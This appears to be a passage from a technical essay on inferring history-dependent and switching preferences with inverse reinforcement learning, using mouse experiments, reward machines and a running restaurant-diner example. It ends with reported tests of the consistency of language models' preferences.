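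Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid towards a goal, with a 30% chance of changing its intention whenever it hit a barrier. HIQL recovered the timing of the switches much better than dynamic IRL did. It also predicted the labyrinth mice's behaviour better, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that animals' intentions change in steps. I put less weight on this comparison because the simulated agent switched abruptly by design, and HIQL predicted its behaviour better even when both methods could use only one reward. Part of HIQL's advantage therefore comes from how it calculates rewards.

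Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. For this task, they defined the state as the last three choices and whether each had produced water, which gives 4³ = 64 states. Models with longer histories predicted new data less accurately, because each extra trial multiplies the number of states by four while the amount of data stays the same. Under one of the three inferred intentions, a mouse tended to switch spouts, even if the last one had just given water. This resembles the rule against having the same dish twice in a row, except that the intention usually lasted only a few trials.

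### Adding a window of history

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SWIRL, which changes earlier models in two ways. The chance of switching intentions depends on the agent's present state as well as its present intention, so a mouse can be more likely to lose interest in water once it is at the water port. Each reward can also depend on the last $L$ states, including the present one.

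If the state includes the weekday, SWIRL can predict the diner's switch to B on Saturday. If the state includes the last dish, SWIRL can represent a diner who never has the same dish twice in a row. But no fixed window is long enough for a diner who never has any dish twice, because that diner may refuse A after having it years ago.

Ke and colleagues first simulated an agent that got water only once per visit to a port, so its reward depended on its present and previous locations. Of the versions they compared, only the one with both changes recovered the true rewards accurately. They then divided the thirsty mice's record into 238 stretches of 500 steps and found three intentions, which they named water, home and explore. Under the explore intention, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for reaching it from elsewhere.

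Longer windows require more computation. A two-step window over 127 nodes needs 127² = 16,129 combined states, and a four-step window needs about 260 million. Most of these states never occur. The 127 nodes form a tree with 126 passages, so a moving mouse can produce only 252 ordered pairs of neighbouring nodes. Ke and colleagues fitted a four-step window in two to three hours. Windows of three and four steps predicted the mice's behaviour better than a two-step window, so the two-step window leaves out some relevant history.

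Adding a two-step history window made predictions worse, however, on a record of mice in an empty arena, which listed behaviours such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues had merged consecutive entries for the same behaviour into one, and they suspect that this obscured the timing. The merging also meant that no behaviour in the record follows itself, so an observer who didn't know about the merging could easily conclude that the mice refused to repeat themselves.

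### Summarizing the history with a network

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a set of numbers and updates them with each new observation. The model (PRISM) uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each intention, so the observer doesn't have to decide in advance how far back to look.

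In PRISM, history affects only which intention is active, and each intention's reward depends only on the current state and action. PRISM would therefore represent a diner who orders A, B, C and D in rotation as someone who switches between four intentions, even if the diner has a single stable wish for variety.

PRISM learns the network and the rewards by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden intentions and improving the model:

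1. Start with arbitrary settings for the network and the $K$ reward functions.
2. For each recorded step, calculate how likely each intention is to have been active, using the formula below.
3. Train the network so that its outputs move closer to these weights.
4. Recalculate each reward function from the whole record, counting each step in proportion to its weight for that intention.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the results settle.

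The weight of intention $k$ at step $t$ is

$$w_{t,k} = \frac{f_{t,k}\;\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_{t,j}\;\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $f_{t,k}$ is the network's probability for the intention, and $\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that an agent with that intention would take the recorded action. Sheng and colleagues prove that updating the network and each reward separately involves no approximation. Under the Boltzmann rule, each reward then has an exact formula.

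Suppose the diner orders A, A, B, B and the observer allows two intentions. At first, the network gives each intention a 50% probability at every meal. The first intention leads to A 60% of the time and the second leads to A 40% of the time. The first intention's weight is then 60% for each A and 40% for each B. If the network learns to match these weights, the next calculation for an A gives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = 69\%$$

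The weight rises to 84% in the third round and 96% in the fourth, so one intention becomes a wish for A and the other a wish for B. The result can depend on the starting values, because the two intentions would have stayed identical if both had started with the same chance of A.

The example assumes that the network can distinguish the A meals from the B meals. If its input contains only earlier meals, it has to find something in the history that predicts the switch. But if its input also contains today's order, it can separate the meals in any record, even if the diner chose by tossing a coin.

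### The frustrated agent

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. The agent moves around a 25-square grid and intends either to reach a goal in the far corner or to return to the start. Each barrier it hits adds 1 to the counter. The probability of switching intention is 0.15 times the counter, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. Two agents on the same square with the same intention can therefore have different chances of switching, such as 15% after hitting one barrier and 45% after hitting three.

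HIQL can't represent this difference. State augmentation could, using 25 × 7 = 175 combinations of square and count, because only counts from 0 to 6 matter. But the observer would have to suspect beforehand that barriers are worth counting.

PRISM predicted new runs best, and HIQL did almost as well. The comparison didn't include SWIRL. Sheng and colleagues knew the agent's true rewards, so they could also measure the difference in value between following the learned rewards and the agent's own behaviour, where a smaller difference is better.

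| Method | Error when heading for the goal | Error when giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

PRISM had the lowest error when the agent was giving up, but the method with one fixed reward had the lowest error when the agent was heading for the goal. So even for an agent built to fit PRISM's assumptions, the method with the best predictions didn't always infer the most accurate reward.

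### The labyrinth scores

On the labyrinth data, PRISM had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with a two-step window. This score is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to moves it wasn't fitted to, so higher is better. If the scores are averages per move, as their size suggests, PRISM typically assigned the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. Guessing at random among four moves would score −1.39.

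The two scores may not measure the same thing. In PRISM's labyrinth experiment, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step. SWIRL's score weighs the intentions using only what came before the move. If PRISM's score uses the network's outputs directly, as its formulas imply, it partly measures how well the model can describe a move it has already been given. With four intentions, the model could then score almost perfectly whatever the mice did, just as four moods can explain any record of the diner's orders. The comparison also left out the longer windows that had worked better for SWIRL.

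You can't tell from the score alone how many intentions the mice have. PRISM scored −0.87 with one intention, −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. On recordings of people operating robot arms, the score was still rising at six intentions. Sheng and colleagues reported results for four, which they named approach, grasp, carry and idle, because additional intentions covered very brief movements that were hard to interpret.

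### Why better predictions don't identify the animal's rewards

Zhu and colleagues describe two intentions in the thirsty mice, "thirsty" and "tired", while Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues describe three in the same mice. The names are also interpretations. A mouse that goes to the entrance and stays there may be tired, or it may feel safer there.

An animal's intentions may not be distinct. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object to methods that assign a single label to each moment. An animal grooming its side, for example, may be combining a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. They represent the behaviour of freely moving animals as a mixture of such patterns whose proportions change smoothly. Abrupt switching is therefore a modelling assumption, and good predictions from a switching model don't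 show that the animal has distinct intentions.

A model can also treat history as part of the reward when history is part of the environment. SWIRL's explore intention rewards a mouse for leaving the port, as if the mouse disliked staying. But if the state included the time since the last drink, a fixed liking for water might explain why the mouse both comes and leaves. The planner-reward ambiguity also remains, because even perfect predictions of the mouse's actions would fit a mouse that hates water and always does what it likes least.

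Brain measurements provide evidence that doesn't come from the animal's choices. Ke and colleagues compared the rewards they inferred in the empty arena with levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlations for the five intentions ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 on data from the same experiment. These results give some support to the inferred rewards, but even the highest correlation accounts for only 23% of the variation.

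### Reward machines

A reward machine represents the agent's memory explicitly as a finite automaton, a fixed set of nodes joined by arrows. Each event has a label that determines which arrow to follow from the current node. The current node and the label together determine the reward, so past events affect the reward only through the current node.

In a standard example, a robot has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in that order. Four nodes are enough, one for each room the robot may have to visit next. A robot that has been through A, B and C still needs to visit D, even if it passes through A again on the way.

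Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, show how to infer a reward machine without seeing its rewards or nodes. The observer knows the environment, the labels, and how likely the robot is to take each action after each history up to some length. If two histories end in the same place but the robot then behaves differently, they must lead to different nodes. For example, a robot in room A heads for B if it has just started, but for D if it has already been through B and C.

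The same reasoning works for the diner if the label is the dish just eaten and the restaurant is a single state. Suppose the diner ranks the dishes A, B, C, D and tries not to order the same dish twice in a row. They order the best permitted dish 91% of the time and each of the other three 3% of the time.

The observer first tries one node. This fails because the diner orders A 91% of the time at the start but only 3% of the time after A. With two nodes, an order of A must lead from the starting node to the second one. After B, C or D, the diner behaves as at the start, so those dishes must lead to the starting node. After two As in a row, the diner still orders B 91% of the time, so another A must keep the machine at the second node.

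| Node | Usual order | Next node after A | Next node after B, C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Second | Start |
| Second | B | Second | Start |

The last step is ordinary IRL, with the node as part of the state. If $\beta = 1$, one solution makes A worth ln(0.91/0.03), or about 3.4, more than each of the other dishes at the starting node, and B worth about 3.4 more than each of the others at the second node.

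For larger problems, Shehab and colleagues give the constraints to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. They start with one node and add another whenever no solution exists. This is a form of Occam's razor, because it finds a smallest machine that fits.

### Machines that behaviour cannot tell apart

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same action probabilities in every situation after every possible history. An observer who sees only behaviour in that environment can at best find a machine equivalent to the true one.

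The diner's two-node machine is policy-equivalent to one with five nodes, one for the start and one for each possible last dish. The two machines make different predictions if A sells out. A diner who has just had B would then usually order C. But the two-node machine's starting node doesn't record that the diner has just had B, and B, C and D are worth the same there, so the machine predicts B a third of the time. The observer has a perfect account of the diner's orders from the full menu but doesn't know the preference behind them.

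A block-stacking robot in Shehab and colleagues' experiments illustrates a more serious ambiguity. If the robot makes two arrangements in the right order, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect the reward, so it moves at random, and an observer can't distinguish permanent success from permanent failure. When the observer allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. When the observer allowed three, only one machine did, ignoring differences in node names, but it merged the two outcomes.

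### How much history is enough

Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer needs to consider only histories up to length

$$|S| \times u_{\max}^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes the machine may have. To see why, run the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. The environment's state and the two nodes can form at most this many combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps in between leaves the robot and both machines where they would have been anyway. Any difference that a long history could reveal therefore already appears in a shorter one.

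For the patrol robot, with 16 squares and four nodes, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, histories of six steps were enough. The six solutions they left were all the same machine with the nodes renamed. Shehab and colleagues used histories of nine steps after adding a hallway between the rooms, because the robot then took longer to reach each room.

In most of their experiments, Shehab and colleagues also assumed that repeating a label has no further effect. In the patrol task, this assumption cut the number of pairs of histories that the solver had to distinguish from 168,341 to 7,264. It makes sense for a robot that may take any number of steps to cross a room, but it would be wrong for a diner who wants a change only after three helpings of A, because the repeats matter.

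Even with a limit of four meals, the diner's two-node machine allows 340 histories of one to four meals. The observer needs the diner's order probabilities after each history, and so needs to see each one many times. An observer can return a robot to its starting state as often as necessary, but can't erase a diner's past meals. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a limited number of runs to future work.

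### Learning the labels and choosing the questions

An observer may not know which events matter to the agent. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels and the machine together, and prove that the same limit on history length applies. In the patrol task, histories of nine steps were enough to recover the machine and the grouping of squares into rooms, though not the names. The method also worked for a warehouse robot that had to collect and deliver items while avoiding a danger zone.

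The patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different nodes, and storing them took almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a method that queries only the most useful pairs. The observer looks for two histories that lead to the same node in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different nodes in the rest, then checks how the robot acts after each. If the robot acts differently, the observer can rule out the candidates in which both histories lead to the same node. If it acts the same, the observer can't rule out any, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

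In the warehouse task, this method started with 10,000 candidates. In the better of two settings, it found the correct machine in all 15 trials using histories of at most 12 steps. Randomly chosen questions had produced no useful constraints, even with histories of 20 steps. In the patrol task, choosing questions reduced the memory for the pairs to about 0.15 gigabytes and halved the running time.

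### The limits they share

All of these methods restrict how the past, or the passage of time, can affect the agent. Dynamic IRL allows a few goal maps with slowly changing weights. HIQL and SWIRL allow a few intentions and a short memory. PRISM's memory can reach further back but has to fit into a small network, and a reward machine has a limited number of nodes. The methods also rely on a fixed choice rule, so a change in behaviour counts as evidence that the reward has changed, not that the agent makes decisions differently.

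Many odd preferences satisfy these restrictions. A table with a different dish for each day of the week needs a machine with at most seven nodes, which advances one node each day, so the limit on history length is 49 meals. The observer must drop the assumption that repeated labels don't matter, because eating A on Monday and again on Tuesday has to move the machine forward two days. A diner who won't repeat a dish until they have had all the others is harder to learn, because the machine has to record every used dish. With 20 dishes, that takes about a million nodes, and the limit rises to about a trillion meals.

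An arbitrary table over histories satisfies none of the restrictions on structure. For two weeks of meals, it has 89,478,485 entries and takes about 179 million bits to write down. A typical PRISM network has about 50,000 adjustable numbers, or 1.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A reward machine would need roughly one node per history. Four intentions, one for each dish, could fit the table, but only if the rule for switching between them were as arbitrary as the table.

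The diner with such a table can still satisfy the fixed choice rule by reliably ordering whatever the table lists. Given this diner's record, the algorithms would still produce intentions, weights or nodes, but their predictions of the next order from earlier meals alone would be right only about a quarter of the time.

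## Wrong assumptions about preferences and the evidence that can correct them

If an observer's predictions are right only a quarter of the time, the observer has a warning that some assumption is wrong. Often there is no such warning, because a wrong assumption can produce a reward function that fits the diner's orders but misrepresents what the diner wants. Some of these errors do damage however small they are, though even a large one can be harmless.

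### Which errors an observer can afford

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors IRL tolerates. Suppose the observer assumes the link $f$ between rewards and policies, but the true link is $g$. An agent with reward $R$ then follows the policy $g(R)$, and the observer looks for a reward $R'$ that would explain it:

$$f(R') = g(R)$$

The mismatch is tolerable if every $R'$ the observer might find is equivalent to $R$. The assumed link must also be able to explain every policy that the true link can produce and, when it is correct, identify the reward up to equivalence. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they make the same policies optimal or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

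| Assumed link | Errors tolerated under the looser standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Causal entropy (the agent also values randomness in its own behaviour) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

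Suppose dishes A, B, C and D are worth 3, 0, 2 and 1 to a diner who orders them 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly conclude that A is best but wrongly rank B second. Another diner, who tries all four dishes before repeating one, orders each a quarter of the time, so the same observer can't tell which dish is the favourite.

Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose that ordering B means sitting at the bar the next day, and that the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Any reward function that fits the diner's orders will fit them just as well if we add 900 to every order of B and subtract 1,000 from every meal at the bar, because the subtraction comes a day later and so counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 today. The observer might therefore settle on the altered function. But if the diner's discount factor is really 0.89,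 the subtraction counts as only 890, and the altered function gives B an extra 10, which is far more than the difference between the best dish and the worst. An error of only 0.001 would have the same effect if the numbers added and subtracted were ten times as large.

A wrong estimate of an action's consequences causes similar trouble. Suppose the observer thinks D makes the diner ill one time in ten. By that estimate, adding 900 to D's value when illness follows and subtracting 100 when it doesn't leaves D's average value unchanged, since 0.1 × 900 = 0.9 × 100. If the true chance is 11%, the same change raises D's average value by 10.

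Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that, for all three links in the table, an observer with even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. These are worst cases, and an observer who favours small rewards would be unlikely to propose a bonus of 900. However, they report that most of their analysis still holds when the observer adds assumptions about which rewards are likely.

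Small errors in the record of behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. With $\beta = 1$, the diner picks A over B 50.5% of the time if A is worth 0.02 more, and 49.5% of the time if B is worth 0.02 more. The observer would need about 27,000 meals, or 74 years, for a 95% chance of seeing the better dish ordered more often. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous link has this weakness. But their proof relies on agents who are nearly indifferent, and such a diner loses very little if the two dishes are mixed up.

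The framework covers rewards that depend on the present state, the action and the next state, and policies that depend only on the present state. It therefore covers history-dependent preferences only if the relevant history is added to the state. For a diner who avoids repeating meals, the state must record past meals. An observer who then considers only rewards that ignore those meals fails one of the conditions above, because such rewards can't explain the diner's choices.

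Augmentation also has a drawback. When the menu is fixed and the state leaves out the past, today's order doesn't affect tomorrow's state, so a wrong discount factor does no harm. When the state includes past meals, every order changes it, so the discount factor matters.

### Stable preferences behind changing behaviour

Exponential discounting itself may be the wrong assumption. Much psychological research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward by $1 + kt$, where $t$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With $k = 1$,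 the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they abandon the plan, although their reward function hasn't changed.

Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount in any other way, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

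Hyperbolic discounting also makes it harder to detect changing tastes from advance orders. Suppose A is worth 6 when the diner eats it, while C is worth nothing at the table but 10 the next day, because the diner feels better. At the table, A is worth 6 and C is worth 10/2 = 5, so the diner orders A. A day earlier, A is worth 6/2 = 3 and C is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so the diner would have ordered C. This looks like a change of taste overnight. To check, the restaurant can ask on Friday for two orders, one for now and one for Saturday. The hyperbolic diner asks for A now and C for Saturday, while someone who has come to think A is best every day asks for A both times.

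Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences and discounting together. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be up close. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

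Their method assigns probabilities to many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discount rate and level of random error, and updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule. In one test, an agent went to a donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the cafe visit to random error. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier visits to the cafe, then asked them to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, and lower ratings to alternatives such as a wish for variety.

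The 59% is only weak support for the cafe, and it rises if the observer initially considers random error less likely. The figure also depends on treating the discounting as a defect in Alice's planning. Another observer could say that Alice wants donuts whenever she is near them, so her preference depends on her circumstances. Her route can't settle which observer is right, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems.

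False beliefs create similar ambiguity. Beth's detour would also make sense if she wanted to eat at a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. A diner who hears that the kitchen has ruined A may switch to B, then return to A on learning that the rumour was false. An observer who didn't know about the rumour would think the diner's tastes had changed twice. The observer also can't fully work out the diner's beliefs from the orders, because behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains.

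Inattention can look like a preference too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) warns that standard IRL may infer a plausible reward from the behavior of people who overlook things. In its driving task, the comparison method could add a bonus for crossing ice patches, so a driver who didn't notice the ice might appear to like it.

### Agents who are still learning what they like

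A new customer doesn't know how the dishes taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent that is still learning what it likes, but never sees the agent's rewards. One of the paper's examples is someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers best.

They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann rule using its own estimates of the rewards, which become accurate over time.

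| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Unproved |
| The Boltzmann policy for the true reward | Impossible in general | Unproved |
| The values of all actions | Impossible in general | Possible |

For a no-regret learner with a single state, the observer can guess that the learner's last choice is best. Suppose dishes A, B, C and D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the diner tries each once, in that order, before ordering A every day. The diner loses 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 by exploring. The observer's guesses lose the same amount one day later, plus any loss from the first guess. Over 1,000 meals, the observer's average loss is less than 0.01 per meal.

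The observer can't do better than finding the favourite, because a diner who has settled on A provides no more evidence about the other options. B might be almost as good as A or much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, whatever method the observer uses, there is some no-regret learner for which the total error about the values grows in proportion to time.

A Boltzmann learner keeps ordering every dish occasionally, so the observer can estimate the dishes' values from how often each is ordered. Suppose A is worth 2 and the other three dishes are worth 0, but the diner treats all four as equal for the first 20 meals. After 40 meals, A makes up about 48% of the orders on average, so the observer estimates that A is worth only 1.0 more than the others. The effect of the early meals fades slowly, and after 400 meals the estimate is about 1.9.

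Methods that detect switches between reward functions, such as SWIRL and PRISM, could classify the first 20 meals as a period of indifference and the rest as a new liking for A. To distinguish learning from changing taste, the restaurant could add a fifth dish. A learner would probably try it a few times and then settle on one dish again, without changing how they rank the original four.

### Why more of the same data may not help

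An observer might hope that a longer record would eventually settle these questions. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a paper about the security of AI systems that draw on personal records, give a short argument for why it may not. Imagine two worlds that produce the same records with the same probabilities, but in which different actions are best. Let $q_0$ be the probability that some procedure picks the action that is best in the first world, and $q_1$ the probability that it picks the one that is best in the second. The procedure has the same information in both worlds, so these probabilities are the same in both. It can pick only one action, so

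$$q_0 + q_1 \le 1$$

At least one of the two probabilities is therefore no more than a half, and in that world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however many records of the same kind are added.

The diner who wants variety and the diner whose defect blocks repeats live in two such worlds. They order the same dishes forever, but the helper should serve A, B, C and D to the first and A every day to the second. The argument doesn't apply to hypotheses that eventually predict different records, such as a weekly table and a die.

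Alpay and Alpay also point out that postponing is itself an action, and may be the best or the worst one available, so failing to identify the best action isn't a reason to postpone. To tell the two worlds apart, an observer needs a reliable statement from the agent, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one in advance.

### What different interventions reveal

Suppose a diner orders A for ten days and then B for ten days. The observer considers four explanations, all of which predict B tomorrow if nothing changes. The table shows what the diner would order after three interventions, each carried out separately.

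| Why the diner switched | Erase the diner's history and memory | Serve only C for two weeks, then offer everything | Convince the diner that A is as good as ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants B from this month on | B | B | B |
| Has tired of A | A | A | B |
| Has learned that B is better | A | B | B |
| Wrongly believes that A has got worse | A | B | A |

The three interventions together separate all four explanations, but no single one does. Without the first, the observer can't tell whether a diner wants B from this month on or has learned that B is better. That intervention is possible with a robot or a computer program, but not with a person.

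If the diner already knows all four dishes, removing A from the menu, and then B as well, reveals how they rank the dishes below their favourite. However, someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake chooses based on what else is on offer, and someone who tires of dishes will have a different history by the time they see the second menu.

The observer can also change what follows from each choice. Suppose the restaurant stops sending people who order B to the bar. Under the altered reward function, with its bonus of 900, the diner would then order B every day. If the diner keeps ordering A, the observer can reject that reward function, which no amount of data from the original environment could rule out. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that enough variation between environments guarantees that a learned reward will work in new environments, even if the observer never fully identifies the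 reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose the environments. Its method first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The paper also proves that the loss from using the learned reward in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds.

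The method assumes that the agent has one reward function throughout, and that the observer knows how reliably the agent chooses better options. A history-dependent diner violates the first assumption. If a strict no-repeat diner orders A and B under one seating rule, then C and D under another, the observer may conclude that the seating matters. If the first rule were then restored and the diner started a new round with A and B, that would seem to confirm the conclusion. Keeping one rule for a whole round would expose the mistake, because the diner would order all four dishes under it.

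Watching several imperfect agents who share the same preferences can also help. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each agent falls short of the best behaviour. Suppose the values of the four dishes add up to 1, and two friends have identical tastes. One always orders A, which the observer knows is at most 0.1 below the best dish. The other always orders B, which the observer knows is at most 0.3 below the best. Values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 fit the first friend's orders but not the second's, while 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 fit both.

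Each new agent can only narrow the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods remain wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method can be made as accurate as one likes. But the observer needs a source for the limits. If the limits are wrong, for example because the second friend actually loses 0.5 per meal, the observer may exclude the true values.

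### Asking about situations that haven't happened

Questions can cover situations that the observer can't create. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong observes that people think about very few of their preferences at any moment. Someone concentrating on an argument isn't thinking about their taste in music, but would have an answer if asked. Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a question or an email, that makes a person imagine some situations and judge one better than another. A one-step hypothetical introduces an issue the person hasn't considered before, such as what rights Neanderthals should have if someone discovered a living tribe.

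The intervention has to be brief and the first in a short period, such as a week, so that it doesn't change the person much. An AI would estimate how the person would respond to each question rather than ask them all, which matters because an actual observer who followed the rule could ask only about 52 questions a year.

Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, and more so on new issues than on familiar ones. A reader asked whether the questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, but that the pattern of contradictions is informative. The reader also worried that people might stick to a random answer and justify it later. Armstrong considers this irrelevant when nobody actually asks the question, but it would matter to a restaurant that did ask it.

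Armstrong accepts that people can be wrong now about what they will prefer later, which is a serious problem when preferences depend on history. The observer's most useful question might be "What would you want after five days of A?", but a diner who has never eaten A for five days may have no idea. Serving A for five days would test the answer, but it would also change the diner's history.

The wording of the observer's question also matters. If asked before setting out where she was going to eat, Alice would name the cafe, which would be a false prediction. She would also name the cafe if asked where she would rather eat, but that answer might well be true.

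### How consistent language models are

Language models are unusually easy to study in this way, because an experimenter can ask one question, erase it and ask another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle. They asked about each pair 20 times, listing each outcome first in half of the trials. They then used some of the comparisons to calculate a utility for each outcome, and tested whether these utilities predicted comparisons left out of the calculation.

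The utilities matched GPT-4o's choices 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. Accuracy rose with the models' general ability. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained cycles, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In larger models, the researchers could also predict the utilities from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the models represent something like these utilities and don't merely make choices that fit them.

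This is strong evidence against an arbitrary table of choices, which would make the unused comparisons unpredictable. But Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent instead of inconsistent. GPT-4o chose its more frequent answer for each pair 90.3% of the time on average. A pair decided entirely by position would score 50%, so at most about 19% of pairs can have been decided that way. The questions also can't test for history dependence, because each was asked independently, with no history.

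A later experiment found large effects of order and context, although in a very small model and on questions of fact. Alpay and Alpay gave Qwen2.5-0.5B invented records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Reversing the two options changed the answer in 19 of 32 cases when the records had labels identifying their sources, and in 27 when they did not. Adding five copies of a false summary to the labelled records changed 21 of 64 answers. Since consistency grows with scale, larger models may behave very differently. One could test them for history-dependent preferences by repeating the same comparisons after different conversations, with a full reset each time.

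### Aiming at something other than preferences

Better evidence about preferences is useful only if preferences are the right thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers shouldn't treat preferences as the basic target of alignment. A preference ranking leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They also deny that rational agents must maximize expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

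The diner's helper might take the role of a good waiter, who brings what people order, warns them about ingredients they can't eat and doesn't exploit their cravings. It could do this without first deciding whether the diner wants variety or has a defect. If the diner does have the defect, though, the helper would keep bringing B, C and D to someone who would be happier with A.

The proposal also still requires inference. People who negotiate a standard will express preferences about it, and those preferences may depend on the day, the phrasing and what they agreed to before. Meeting a standard can take inference too, as when a good waiter has to work out what a customer means by "the usual".
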